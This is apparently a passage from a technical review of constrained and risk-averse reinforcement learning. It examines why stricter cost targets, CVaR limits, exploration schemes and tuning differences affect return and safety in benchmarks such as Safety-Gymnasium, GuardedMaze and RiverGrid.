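The strictly trained robot beats the other on both return and mean cost. This does not violate the inequality V*(d') ≤ V*(d), because the budget of 25 also allowed the detour and the other robot failed to find it. But the gain depends on which alternatives to the short cut exist. If the only low-cost alternative were standing still, the same rise in λ would push the robot towards a safe policy with no return, much as CPO's updates did in the two-decision problem with a zero-cost target.

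The paper by Milosevic and colleagues supports the argument with an illustration of a curved constraint surface, not a measurement. Their method, C3PO, lets each update use up only a fraction w of the remaining budget. If w is 0.5 and the budget is 25, a policy's cost may rise from 5 to 15, then 20, then 22.5. In effect, the target is strict early on and loosens towards the real one. They report better performance and tighter control of cost than existing methods of the same family. This is some evidence for approaching the limit slowly, but it doesn't favour a target that stays strict to the end. A policy with rising cost would also reach a permanently lower limit sooner.

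Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue for the opposite approach in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that if every policy with the highest unconstrained return breaks the cost limit, then every optimal policy for the constrained problem has a cost exactly at the limit. If a policy's cost were below the limit, mixing in a little of a higher-return, higher-cost policy would raise the return without breaking the limit, so the original policy could not be optimal. Their algorithm therefore lowers the cost when it is above the limit and raises it when it is below. On PointGoal1 it earned the highest return, while two more conservative methods stayed well below the limit and earned less.

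Their theorem covers all possible policies in a problem with finitely many states and actions. Fan and colleagues note that a neural network may have additional local stationary points, and that their own convergence result guarantees only a stationary point on the limit, which may not be the best one. *Characterizing nonconvex boundaries via scalarization* (2025) similarly notes that when the set of allowed policies is non-convex, policy-gradient methods may struggle to find the policies on its boundary. The two positions are therefore compatible, because the best policy may lie exactly on the limit even if a learner that heads straight for the limit ends up at the wrong point on it.

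### Why a problem without a duality gap can still trap a learner

The zero-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues might seem to rule out such traps. For each λ, the Lagrangian has a highest value that any policy achieves. The smallest of these values across all λ is never lower than the best return within the budget, and the difference between the two is the duality gap. If the gap is zero, a search over multipliers gives the right answer.

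A class of two policies shows how a gap arises. Policy A has a return of 100 and a cost of 40, while policy B has a return of 20 and a cost of 0. The budget is 25, so only B is within budget and the best allowed return is 20. The Lagrangian is 100 − 15λ for A and 20 + 25λ for B. The larger of the two is smallest at λ = 2, where both equal 70, so the gap between this value and the best allowed return is 50. If the class also contained every mixture of A and B, the learner could use A in 62.5 per cent of episodes and B in the rest. That mixture has a cost of 25 and a return of 70, so the gap disappears. The set of all policies always contains an equivalent of such a mixture, but a restricted class may not.

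Neural networks lie somewhere in between. Paternain and colleagues show that restricting the policies lowers the dual value by at most an amount proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy and γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, ε is multiplied by 100. They acknowledge that commonly used networks generally cannot imitate every policy closely, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. For example, such a policy cannot represent an even split between swerving left and swerving right.

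They measured the gap in a small grid world where an agent must cross one of two bridges to reach a goal, and must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. When they solved the inner problem exactly at each step, the gap effectively vanished. When they forced the agent to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike, the gap grew with the size of the groups, and the agent could not learn the task with the largest groups.

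When there is a duality gap, a stricter target can improve safety, but it does not increase the return. With only A and B available, training switches between them as λ crosses 2. To average a cost of 25, it must spend 62.5 per cent of its time on A, which leaves a 37.5 per cent chance of stopping on B, the safe policy. A target of 10 raises that chance to 75 per cent but lowers the average return from 70 to 40.

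The convergence proof does not address local optima, because it assumes that, for every λ, the reinforcement learning algorithm comes within a fixed distance of the best policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* concludes from the zero gap that constrained learning is no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from finding the right multipliers. But ordinary reinforcement learning has local optima too, so the theorem neither supports nor refutes the landscape argument.

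The experiments support the argument only weakly. A policy trapped by the limit should be at the limit, but on Ant, where return increased the most, Keswani's SAC-Lagrangian policies ended well within it on average. They may have got stuck earlier in training, when λ was high, or reached a local optimum unrelated to safety. In the sweep over α, returns stayed competitive even at α = 1, where a trap under the mean constraint should have lowered them.

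In HalfCheetah, a robot running just above the speed threshold can remove nearly all its cost by slowing down slightly, so two very similar policies can have very different costs. The policies in Tetteh and Fleming's tests had average costs of either zero or several hundred, but this gap doesn't establish that the landscape has two separate peaks.

Training a policy at a target of 10 and then continuing to train it at 25 would test the landscape argument directly. If the policy keeps its high return and low cost, the better solution was stable under the loose target and the original run at 25 had failed to reach it. If its results drift back to those of the original run, a local optimum is not the explanation.

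### What tail estimates cost

Training on only the worst share α of episodes discards the rest of the data, which reduces sample efficiency by a factor of 1/α (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022, *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*). Predicting costs with a network does not avoid the problem. Keswani and colleagues prove that if the network's root-mean-square error across all quantiles of the cost distribution is e, the error in CVaR is at most e/√α, a bound that grows as α shrinks. The table uses a batch of 400 episodes and e = 2.

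| α | Episodes used | Largest possible error in CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 6.3 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 8.9 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 20.0 |

Guaranteeing a true CVaR of at most 25 at α = 0.1 would require a training limit of 18.7, which adds a safety margin to an already strict target. Keswani's team calculated this correction but didn't use it in their experiments, because the bound is a worst case and the network's training loss soon became small.

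Greenberg's team also found a more serious failure, which they call "blindness to success". Their agent moves through a maze in which the shortest route to the goal passes through a zone that is guarded in a fifth of episodes. When the zone is guarded, crossing it loses the agent 32 points on average. A longer route avoids the zone. The short route has the higher average return, but the long route has the higher average over the worst 5 per cent of episodes, which the standard tail method is designed to maximize. During training the agent took the long route in up to half of its episodes, but it never learned from them because none was among the worst 5 per cent.

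In most training steps, the agent wandered until time ran out in all the worst episodes, and each had a return of −32. The method weights each episode by how far its return falls below the cut-off for the worst 5 per cent. In these steps the cut-off was also −32, so every weight was zero and learning stopped. Larger batches do not help. If a share β of episodes ties for the worst return and β exceeds the tail fraction α, the chance of escaping this stall within n steps is at most n·exp(−2N(β − α)²), which shrinks as the batch size N grows. With β at 25 per cent, α at 5 per cent and 400 episodes per batch, this bound is below one in ten million even after a million steps.

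This result applies only partly to the methods that limit the CVaR of cost. The maze agent learned everything from its worst episodes, whereas WCSAC and SL-SAC learn about reward from all their data and use the tail only for cost. They can still learn how to earn reward from a good episode, but they learn little from it about how to be safe, and the cost term dominates when λ is large. Greenberg and colleagues report similar limitations in methods that predict a whole distribution of returns.

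The remedy has two parts. The first is a schedule that starts training on all episodes (α = 1) and narrows steadily to the intended tail over the first 80 per cent of the run. The second is to oversample difficult conditions, for example by making guards more common and their penalties larger, and to reweight the episodes so that the estimates still describe the original maze. In the ideal case, this second part cuts the variance of the updates by a factor of α and recovers the lost efficiency. In the maze, the agent learned the short route with the schedule alone, failed to learn the long one with oversampling alone, and learned the long one with both.

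The combination also worked in a driving game with α at 1 per cent, where it reduced the tail cost by 28 per cent. The standard tail method did worse there than ordinary training, even in the tail. In a third task, allocating servers to handle user requests, the standard method kept eight servers running at all times. The combined method kept five and added more when demand surged, which gave better results in the tail and on average.

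Greenberg's schedule and ADRC's moving limit both go from loose to strict, while C3PO's effective target goes from strict to loose. The difference may come from the starting policies. ADRC's schedule is meant for a policy that starts over the limit, and C3PO's gradual approach applies to one that starts under it, so both avoid a sudden large correction. Oversampling requires at least partial control over the training conditions. A simulator can add hazards on demand, but developers who collect data on real roads can choose little more than the route and the time of day.

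## Fourth explanation: strictness changes what the agent explores

A strict target changes an agent's training data as a side effect, whereas oversampling changes it on purpose. The agent learns from episodes that its own policy produces, so if the target steers the policy away from a route early in training, the agent gathers little experience of that route and may never learn how good it was. This helps if the route was too dangerous but hurts if the agent should have taken it, and more of the experiments show harm than benefit.

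### The case for starting strict

Under a loose target, a policy can settle into behaviour with high reward and high cost before the multiplier is large enough to stop it. This behaviour is then hard to unlearn because the policy rarely tries anything else. Suppose it takes a dangerous shortcut in 99 per cent of episodes and a safe detour in the rest. A batch of 30 episodes has a 74 per cent chance of containing no detours, and the agent learns nothing from such a batch about how to improve the detour. If a strict target applies from the start, while the policy still picks each route about half the time, each batch contains about 15 detours. The agent can reinforce the best of them, so later batches contain more safe behaviour to improve on.

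*Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) describes a toy problem, RiverGrid, in which starting with a loose limit causes this kind of problem. An agent has to cross a grid to a goal, with a limit on how many steps it may spend on river tiles. In one version the limit is a single step, so the best allowed path goes around the water. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both found that path when the limit applied from the start. When the limit instead began loose and tightened to one step on a linear, cosine or exponential schedule, both algorithms ended with a policy that broke the limit under all three schedules.

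In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) started with a strict budget and then relaxed it, going from 10 to 25 in steps of 5 on six Safety Gym tasks. They had found that lower budgets produced smaller bursts of cost during training, and they suspect that a policy learns "extremely unsafe" actions quickly. Their method, Simmer, had very similar returns to the PID multiplier method and generally lower costs. But Simmer also gives the policy a running balance of its remaining budget, as Saute RL does, which the PID baseline lacked. A pendulum task gives a cleaner comparison. With a per-case constraint, both versions had the running balance, and raising the budget gradually still reduced the number of episodes over the limit. With a mean-cost constraint, the balance alone removed almost all violations, so the schedule was hardly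 needed.

The direct evidence is limited to a tiny grid and some reductions in cost, with no clear increase in return. In both papers, training finished at the evaluation limit, so neither tested a stricter final target. The habit explanation also fits some of the earlier robot results better than others. Tetteh and Fleming's SAC-Lagrangian policies on HalfCheetah ended far over budget, and they seem to have learned to run fast but never to slow down. On Ant, where return rose most, Keswani and colleagues' SAC-Lagrangian policies had low returns and stayed well under budget, which is the opposite of what a reckless habit would produce.

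### An agent that takes neither path

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the guarded maze used by Greenberg's team so that danger counts as a cost separate from the reward. The short route has a cost of 2 without the guard and 20 with it, while the long route always has a cost of 4. The cost limit is 5, and the agent cannot see in advance whether the guard is there.

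| Route | Mean cost, guard in 15% of episodes | Mean cost, guard in 10% | CVaR (α = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4.7 | 3.8 | 20 |
| Long | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both routes meet a mean-cost limit of 5, but only the long one meets a limit of 5 on the worst twentieth of episodes. SAC-Lagrangian, which limits the mean, took the short route in every run, as it should. WCSAC, which limits the CVaR, should have taken the long one, but it often took neither and never reached the goal. The agent loses one point on each of the first 32 steps and gains 16 for reaching the goal, so it scores at least −16 by any route to the goal and about −32 if it wanders until time runs out.

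McCarthy's team proposes ORAC (optimistic risk-averse actor critic), which has the same CVaR limit as WCSAC but explores more freely. The table shows how often each method found the long route in ten runs of 500,000 steps, and the average number of steps it took.

| Guard probability | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 60% / 308,000 | 100% / 230,000 |
| 0.1 | 30% / 425,000 | 80% / 263,000 |

With only ten runs each, a gap this large in ORAC's favour would arise by chance roughly 4 per cent of the time at either guard probability. ORAC's main advantage is that it finds the route more often. The step counts are less informative than they look, because the researchers recorded each failed run as 500,000 steps. At a guard probability of 0.15, WCSAC's six successful runs must have averaged about 180,000 steps, fewer than the average for ORAC's ten.

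The maze resembles the invented example in the previous explanation, where a strict target made a robot give up a short cut for a better detour. In the maze, however, a strict target frequently left the agent with no route. McCarthy and colleagues reason that WCSAC overestimates the cost of the long route and so avoids trying it. They don't report the estimates that would confirm this, but ORAC changes only how the agent collects data, so its success is good evidence that exploration was the problem.

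### How ORAC explores under a strict target

ORAC leaves WCSAC's multiplier, policy updates and CVaR limit as they are. It adds a second policy, whose only job is to choose actions during training. Several networks, each starting from different random weights, predict the cost of an action, and they disagree most where the agent has little experience. The second policy uses an optimistic estimate:

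optimistic cost = average prediction − β · (spread of the predictions)

It treats reward the same way, adding the spread instead of subtracting it. It then shifts the ordinary policy's action towards higher optimistic reward and lower optimistic cost, weighting cost by

max(0, λ − (limit − optimistic cost))

Suppose λ is 3 and two networks estimate the CVaR of the long route as 4 and 8. The average, 6, is over the limit of 5, which would discourage the agent from taking the route. The spread (the standard deviation) is 2, so with β = 2, the value used in the maze, the optimistic cost is 6 − 2 × 2 = 2. The weight on cost is then 3 − (5 − 2) = 0, and the agent tries the route. With experience, both networks' estimates converge to the true cost of 4, which is under the limit even without optimism. On the short route, once the agent has met the guard often enough for both networks to predict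 20, the spread is zero, the weight rises to 18 and the second policy avoids that route. The permitted shift shrinks to zero over training, so by the end the agent collects data with its ordinary policy.

Freer exploration mattered much less in Safety-Gymnasium. McCarthy's team trained ten seeds of each method on two navigation tasks with a limit of 10. Each cell gives the return, then the mean cost.

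| Method | PointGoal1 | PointButton1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian (mean) | 35.1 / 15.5 | 14.6 / 19.7 |
| WCSAC (worst half) | 33.8 / 5.0 | 14.2 / 6.7 |
| ORAC (worst half) | 34.2 / 4.9 | 13.9 / 5.4 |
| WCSAC (worst quarter) | 32.1 / 3.9 | 10.1 / 4.7 |
| ORAC (worst quarter) | 32.8 / 3.9 | 11.2 / 4.7 |

The returns of ORAC and WCSAC never differ by much more than a point, which is within the variation between seeds. Compared with SAC-Lagrangian, limiting cost in the worst half of episodes cut mean cost by two thirds and lowered return by only 3 or 4 per cent, whereas in Keswani and colleagues' experiments WCSAC lost most of its return on PointGoal1. McCarthy's version used five cost networks and a form of CVaR that is easier to optimize. With the original form, mean costs were higher, at 8.0 and 14.8. A strict tail target therefore doesn't have to cause a large loss of return in robot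 navigation, and how well the algorithm estimates the tail may matter more than how widely it explores.

In CityLearn, a simulation of a building that has to stay at a comfortable temperature through random power cuts, the strict target greatly reduced return. Mean cost fell from 773 with SAC-Lagrangian to 623 with WCSAC, against a limit of 720, but return fell from −606 to −1,418. ORAC had almost the same cost as WCSAC and a return of −1,299, so it recovered about 15 per cent of the lost return. SAC-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit, so a compliant policy could not have achieved all of its return.

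### Loosening first and tightening later

Another remedy is to relax the limit early in training and restore it later. This worked in a second version of RiverGrid, where the agent has to cross at least five river tiles and the limit is five, so the only acceptable plan is to go straight ahead. Both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian learned to stay where they were when that limit applied from the start, but found the best path under any of the three loosened schedules.

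Shperberg and colleagues also designed a responsive schedule, which tightens the limit only once return and cost have both stopped changing and the policy meets the current limit. If the policy is stuck above the limit, the schedule adds noise to the agent's actions. With this schedule, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both found the path round the water in the first RiverGrid problem, where the fixed schedules had failed. On three crowded Safety Gym tasks, with five seeds each, the agent trained under looser limits for 95 per cent of its 10 million steps and under the real limit for the rest. The responsive schedule raised PPO-Lagrangian's final return by 40 to 900 per cent while still meeting the limit, though gains as large as 900 per cent probably mean that the baseline had learned very little. CPO's return rose by 15 to 80 per cent, but CPO broke the limit with or without a schedule. The paper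 does not address whether a limit tighter than the final one could help.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, loosen the limit for CPO mainly when an update moves the policy away from unsafe situations. The extra allowance is the predicted future cost multiplied by

a(1 − b)/(1 − a)

where b is 1 while an episode is within budget and falls towards 0 as it goes over, and a shrinks from nearly 1 to 0 during training. With b at 0.5, the factor is 4.5 when a is 0.9 and only 0.06 when a is 0.1. Across four tasks the method earned more than most of its competitors and ended at or close to the limit. Removing the main part of the extra allowance lowered return substantially, but the full method's costs were slightly higher, so not all of its gain came free.

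In one of their tasks, a four-legged robot walks to a goal. They set the limit close to the average cost of TRPO, an algorithm that ignores cost, so the limit ruled out almost no good behavior. Some of the constrained baselines still did much worse than TRPO. The final target can hardly explain that gap, so the cause is probably the constraint's effect during learning. Xu's team blames restricted exploration, and their own method eventually came close to TRPO's performance.

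However, starting with a loose budget is not enough by itself. Ma, Ji and Gao (2024), in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with a budget that fell gradually to its final value. The robot earned a normalized reward of 0.86, against 0.85 with the budget fixed throughout, each with a standard deviation of 0.03. The reward was high while the budget was loose and dropped as the budget tightened. Their own method, which scored 0.93, alternates between raising reward without exceeding the current cost and lowering cost without giving up the reward just gained. Protecting the reward during the tightening seems to have helped. Their results on simpler tasks were mixed. On PointCircle1, the method left almost the whole budget unused and earned less than the same algorithm with a fixed budget.

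The looser first stage in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* found high returns and also produced more unsafe episodes, which the algorithm needs as examples of what to avoid. A version that learned only from good episodes did worse on both tasks where the researchers tested it. An agent whose data contain only safe behaviour may have the same difficulty, since it has few examples of where behaviour becomes unsafe. But unlike the methods it beat, this method also learns by imitation, so the size of its advantage is weak evidence of how much the looser start helped.

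### Strictness of the target and strictness of data collection

Lowering d' in the Lagrangian method lowers the limit that the finished policy should meet, and it also restricts what the policy does while collecting its own data. The methods above separate these two effects. ORAC uses a second policy, and the schedules change the limit over time. In most of these experiments, the agent did better when the final target stayed the same and data collection was less restricted.

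Restricting data collection does help avoid accidents during training. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a network to overestimate the probability of failure. Before each step, the agent proposes an action and takes it only if the estimate is below a threshold. Otherwise it proposes another, up to 100 times. Stricter thresholds led to fewer failures in every environment, but reward grew more slowly. Even a threshold of zero did not prevent failures early in training, when the network was still inaccurate.

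The threshold in that method limits the policy updates as well as the choice of actions, so the comparison cannot show which of the two slowed learning. The paper's convergence theorem doesn't settle it either. The theorem bounds how far return can fall short of the optimum, and a stricter threshold χ loosens the bound through a factor

K ≤ (1 − χ) + 4√(2δ)γ/(1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and δ limits how far each update can move the policy. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 5,600, so lowering χ from 0.1 to 0 hardly changes K. If the threshold has a large effect on the bound, it must work through the multipliers, which the bound also includes.

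Bharadhwaj and colleagues report that, despite slower learning, the agent trained with a threshold of 0.03 achieved task reward comparable to or better than that of all the methods they tested, including one with no safety constraint. This is probably because a failure ends the episode, so an agent that avoids failures collects more experience of the task. A collision also ended the episode for He and colleagues' robot, but driving through a hazard does not end it in Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks.

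The two RiverGrid problems suggest that the success of relaxed training also depends on whether the best safe path is the one a reckless agent would take anyway. If it is, the agent learns that path during relaxed training and keeps it under the final limit. Otherwise, the agent learns a habit that it has to abandon. GuardedMaze's best safe path is not the reckless one, but ORAC still succeeded there, perhaps because its exploration relaxes the limit only where the cost is uncertain. A schedule that relaxes the limit everywhere also attracts the agent to routes it already knows are dangerous.

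### Training both targets on the same data

To isolate the effect of exploration, researchers could train two policies on the same fixed set of recorded episodes, one with a strict target and one with a loose target. Neither policy would act in the environment until the final test, so the target could not affect the training data. If the strict target still produced a better policy, the gain would have to come from something other than exploration, such as a safety margin or a better learning signal.

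A test with two sets of recordings would be more informative. Suppose ordinary training gives a return of 1,700 with a target of 25 and 2,800 with a target of 10. Researchers save all the episodes from both runs and train new learners on each set with each target. If a learner with the target of 25 reaches about 2,800 on the strict run's episodes, then those episodes explain the gain. If it stays near 1,700, while a learner with the target of 10 reaches 2,800 on the loose run's episodes, then the target itself explains the gain. The comparison between ORAC and WCSAC already does the reverse, keeping the target the same and changing the data. In GuardedMaze, the change in data collection was enough to turn failure into success.

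The experiment would suit SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC, which can reuse old episodes, better than PPO-Lagrangian, which needs new ones for each update. The main difficulty is that a network has to estimate the danger of actions that the recordings don't contain. A strict run may include so few dangerous actions that a learner with a loose target rates them as safe and fails for that reason alone. Recording episodes from many policies, some cautious and some reckless, would reduce this problem for both learners.

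## The sceptical view: other differences between the methods explain the gain

The four explanations above all assume that the stricter target causes the improvement. Sceptics doubt this because most comparisons are between an algorithm with a strict target and a different algorithm with a loose one. The two often differ in how many networks they use, how they train those networks and how they update the multiplier, and any of these differences can change both return and cost. Researchers may also have tuned the loose baseline so poorly that almost any change would have improved it.

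### Baselines that miss their own limit

Suppose a policy has a cost of 45 and will not slow down until λ reaches 5. With a target of 25 and a step size of 0.001, each update adds 0.02 to λ, so λ needs 250 updates to reach 5. If training stops after 200, the policy is still over its limit. With a target of 5, each update adds 0.04, and λ reaches 5 after 125. But doubling the step size and keeping the target at 25 has the same effect, and starting λ at 5 is faster still. A researcher who tried only the lower target would attribute the gain to the stricter target when it came from a stronger penalty.

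Real systems are sensitive to these settings. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to the software library that both main robot studies drew on, warns that a large starting value or learning rate for the multiplier can lead to low reward, while smaller ones can lead to violations. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found the same sensitivity to the learning rate, especially in feasible actor-critic, which sets a multiplier for each state. Poor tuning can therefore hurt strict methods too.

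*Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) tests a method that raises λ when cost exceeds the limit or when an image-recognition model detects danger ahead. On a hard driving task, five runs with identical settings, including the target, finished with λ anywhere from 0.10 to 0.93. At 0.10, 55 per cent of test episodes had a cost more than four times the limit, and at 0.93 the return collapsed. Starting λ at 0.5 instead of 0.001 cut the share of episodes over the limit from 39 to 28 per cent with the same target, although five seeds are too few to rule out chance.

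The same researchers checked whether their method merely had the same effect as lowering the limit. They retrained the PPO-Lagrangian baseline with limits of 15, 25 and 35, using one seed. Return and cost hardly changed, and the policy exceeded its limit each time. Lowering the limit therefore does not always fix a failing baseline.

Loose baselines also don't always fail. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark with ten seeds per method, plain PPO-Lagrangian was the only baseline to meet every cost limit on Levels 2 and 3. In *HASARD* (2025), where agents act on camera images, PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to each of several limits, and tighter limits gave lower rewards, as elementary theory predicts. This fits the sceptic's view that stricter targets raise return only where the baseline does badly.

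The results of Keswani and colleagues fit the sceptical view less neatly. Their SAC-Lagrangian policies exceeded the budget on four of ten tasks. WCSAC improved both return and cost on four tasks, but only one of these, Swimmer, was a task where SAC-Lagrangian had exceeded the budget. Exceeding the budget also cannot explain the large gain on Ant, though poor tuning might, because Tetteh and Fleming trained a much better baseline on that task.

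### What the ablations separate

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method and retrains it. Tetteh and Fleming ran ablations of OQ-SAC. One variant penalized the average of all predicted costs instead of the worst quarter, with the same λ. Another kept the tail penalty but dropped the shift in exploration towards promising actions. Each cell gives the return, then the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes.

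| Variant | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Full OQ-SAC | 2868 / 0 | 877 / 1.0 |
| Mean-cost penalty | 2948 / 0 | 1246 / 0.5 |
| No exploration shift | 2908 / 0 | 1162 / 5.4 |

Every variant passed the tail test on all three seeds, so a safe tail did not depend on a tail-focused penalty. The penalty did not visibly increase returns either. The mean-cost variant's 369-point lead on Hopper is unreliable because it is smaller than the standard deviation across seeds for either method (398 and 556). On HalfCheetah, the two variants trained for twice as long as the full method, so their returns aren't directly comparable with those of the full method.

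These results count against the special value of tail-focused targets, but not against strictness in general. The fixed λ on HalfCheetah was 25, so the penalty subtracted 25 points for each step above the speed threshold, while the policy earned only about 3 points of reward per step. A penalty that heavy pushes cost close to zero whether it applies to the mean or the tail, so the mean-cost variant was in effect training against a much stricter limit than the budget.

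Tetteh and Fleming did not remove both parts at once. All three variants also share features that a plain baseline lacks, including three cost-predicting networks, extra training on costly steps and a λ chosen for each task. Any of these could explain OQ-SAC's advantage over SAC-Lagrangian.

Fixing the multiplier λ may matter a great deal. In one run on Ant, Tetteh and Fleming let λ react to cost as usual. The logged return was 2,715 after 688,000 training steps, but the finished policy scored −628, with a tail cost of 6.1. With λ fixed, three runs averaged a return of 2,656 and a tail cost of 0.9. The gap of nearly 3,300 points in return is almost three times WCSAC's gain over SAC-Lagrangian on the same task. But the reactive multiplier was run with only one seed, and Tetteh and Fleming say the comparison does not show that fixed multipliers are better in general. Their version of WCSAC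 also had a fixed λ and did badly on Ant.

SL-SAC, the method of Keswani and colleagues, combines a CVaR limit with a noisy optimizer, which adds random noise to each adjustment of the reward-predicting networks' parameters so that they do not settle too early on a poor solution. Replacing it with a standard optimizer, and changing nothing else, lowered the final return and made cost more variable. The sweep over α changed average cost but left returns competitive throughout. So within SL-SAC the noisy optimizer seems to account for higher return, and the CVaR limit for lower cost. The paper reports both comparisons only as learning curves, so we can't quantify either contribution.

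SL-SAC also uses three pairs of reward-predicting networks, while the baselines use one. With a single pair, it still stayed safe and earned returns comparable to or better than the baselines', so its larger size is not the main reason for its success. How it combines the networks' predictions matters more, since SL-SAC failed to learn Walker2d at all when it used the lowest prediction instead of averaging across pairs.

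The noisy optimizer cannot explain WCSAC's return on Ant, because WCSAC does not use it. According to the published settings, WCSAC and SAC-Lagrangian use the same network sizes, batch sizes, discount factors and optimizer, and differ only in how they predict and penalize cost. A run of WCSAC with α = 1 would separate the effect of predicting a cost distribution from the effect of penalizing its tail, but Keswani and colleagues do not report one.

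An optimizer can also improve the worst outcomes without a training target aimed at them. *SHAPO* (2026) changes the policy update to favour solutions that still work after small changes to the network's parameters. When added to four safe-learning algorithms and tested on four tasks, it improved safety, return or both in every combination. It also consistently reduced the least safe episodes on Ant and Walker2d, whereas the original algorithms did not.

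*Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) tests what a distribution-predicting network contributes by itself. Its method, SDAC, limits the mean cost plus a multiple of the cost's standard deviation, using the formula given earlier for normally distributed costs. SDAC differs from an older method, OffTRC, in two ways that matter on a task with one constraint. Its networks predict whole distributions of rewards and costs, and they score each action in each situation instead of each situation alone.

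On a navigation task, a version of SDAC with only the distributional networks got about the same return as full SDAC, but its cost settled above the limit of 0.025 per step. A version with only the action scores reduced cost quickly but had the lowest return. The distributional networks therefore improved return but were not enough on their own to meet the cost limit. Methods with tail limits usually need such networks, so when one outperforms a plain mean-cost method, the gain can come from better prediction rather than from the limit. This may not apply directly to WCSAC, which predicts a distribution only for cost.

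Kim and colleagues also found that WCSAC's cost hardly changed between α = 0.25 and α = 1. They attribute this to its design, which averages tail estimates over many situations instead of limiting the tail of the total cost. If WCSAC behaved the same way on Ant, its high return there had little to do with strictness.

### Reporting the best of several targets

A researcher who tries three training targets and reports the best one will usually find an improvement even if the target makes no difference. If the three targets are equally good and their results are normally distributed, the best result will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above the true mean.

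Choosing the best of three targets could account for much of PPO-Lagrangian's return of 1,319 on Hopper, compared with an average of 517 (standard deviation 597) at the ordinary target. If all three targets were equally good and all three policies passed the tail test, the best return would average about 1,020 by chance, and would reach 1,319 or more about a quarter of the time.

The bias grows with the number of settings and shrinks with the number of seeds. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured it by first running every setting 250 times to find which was really best. When researchers tuned each task separately with ten seeds or fewer, as is common, the results were far too optimistic, and algorithms with more settings to tune benefited most. A tail-focused method has at least one more setting than a mean-cost method, namely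 α. Keswani and colleagues chose α = 0.5 and the number of reward networks from ablations on the same benchmark tasks, but took most other settings from OmniSafe's defaults.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a two-stage remedy. Researchers pick the best setting using a few seeds, then rerun it with new seeds, typically many more, and report only the new results. This gives an unbiased score for the chosen target, but researchers may still choose the wrong target in the first stage. A fair comparison would also require tuning the loose baseline equally, including its multiplier's starting value and learning rate.

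### Estimating the worst tenth from ten episodes

The worst tenth of 100 test episodes is only ten episodes, so a few rare accidents decide the result. For example, a policy with a cost of 100 in 3 per cent of episodes and no cost in the rest has an average cost of 30 over its worst tenth, which exceeds a budget of 25. In a test of 100 episodes, the estimated average is ten times the number of accidents, so the policy passes if it has two or fewer, which happens 42 per cent of the time. With 1,000 test episodes, it would still pass about 20 per cent of the time.

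Selection makes matters worse, because if a researcher trains three such policies with different targets, the chance that at least one passes is 80 per cent. In their main experiments, Tetteh and Fleming require a method to pass on every seed. This is a useful safeguard, since three such policies would all pass only 7 per cent of the time, but their comparison of lower targets used a single seed.

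Small samples also tend to make the tail look too safe. The 90/10 policy described earlier has a true tail cost of 100, which no estimate can exceed. An estimate from 100 episodes falls below 100 whenever fewer than ten of them have accidents, so it averages about 88. With ten episodes, the worst tenth is a single episode, and the estimate averages 65.

Estimates of financial risk have the same problem. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop, 2021) notes that simple averaging works poorly for very extreme risks because so little data lies in the tail. *Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails* (2022) found that standard estimators understated CVaR with samples of 50. A common correction is to resample the data many times, but *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) points out that this still tends to understate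 risk, since the sample may contain no extreme cases.

Other differences between the methods can also make strict training look worse than it is. On PointGoal1, one of the stricter constraints that failed set its multiplier, λ, from the worst tenth of the last ten training episodes. In the version that used CVaR directly, λ therefore depended on one episode at a time. The constraint may have failed more because the tail was poorly estimated than because the target was bad.

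### Comparing methods at equal cost

When a strict method has lower cost and slightly lower return than a loose one, the difference may only reflect a different balance between return and cost. The loose method might have achieved the same results with a lower target. A fair comparison requires training each method at several targets, plotting each policy's test return and mean cost, and comparing the resulting curves.

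Suppose a mean-cost method produces one policy with a return of 92 at a cost of 20, and another with a return of 80 at a cost of 10. Choosing between them with equal probability before each episode gives an average return of 86 at an average cost of 15. A tail-focused method with a return of 84 at a cost of 15 is therefore worse than this mixture, even though it is safer than the first policy and has a higher return than the second. A tail-focused method with a return of 90 at that cost would have a real advantage.

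By this standard, many published results are hard to interpret. In experiments by McCarthy's team, for instance, WCSAC had a third of SAC-Lagrangian's mean cost on PointGoal1 and almost the same return, but the team did not compare it with SAC-Lagrangian trained to an equally low mean cost.

Cost alone can mislead even more. In a racing task in *Seeing Before Colliding*, PPO-Lagrangian had very high costs in 2 per cent of test episodes, compared with 8 per cent for the new method. PPO-Lagrangian's rate was lower mostly because it hardly moved on tracks it had not seen in training, where its average return was about 0.1.

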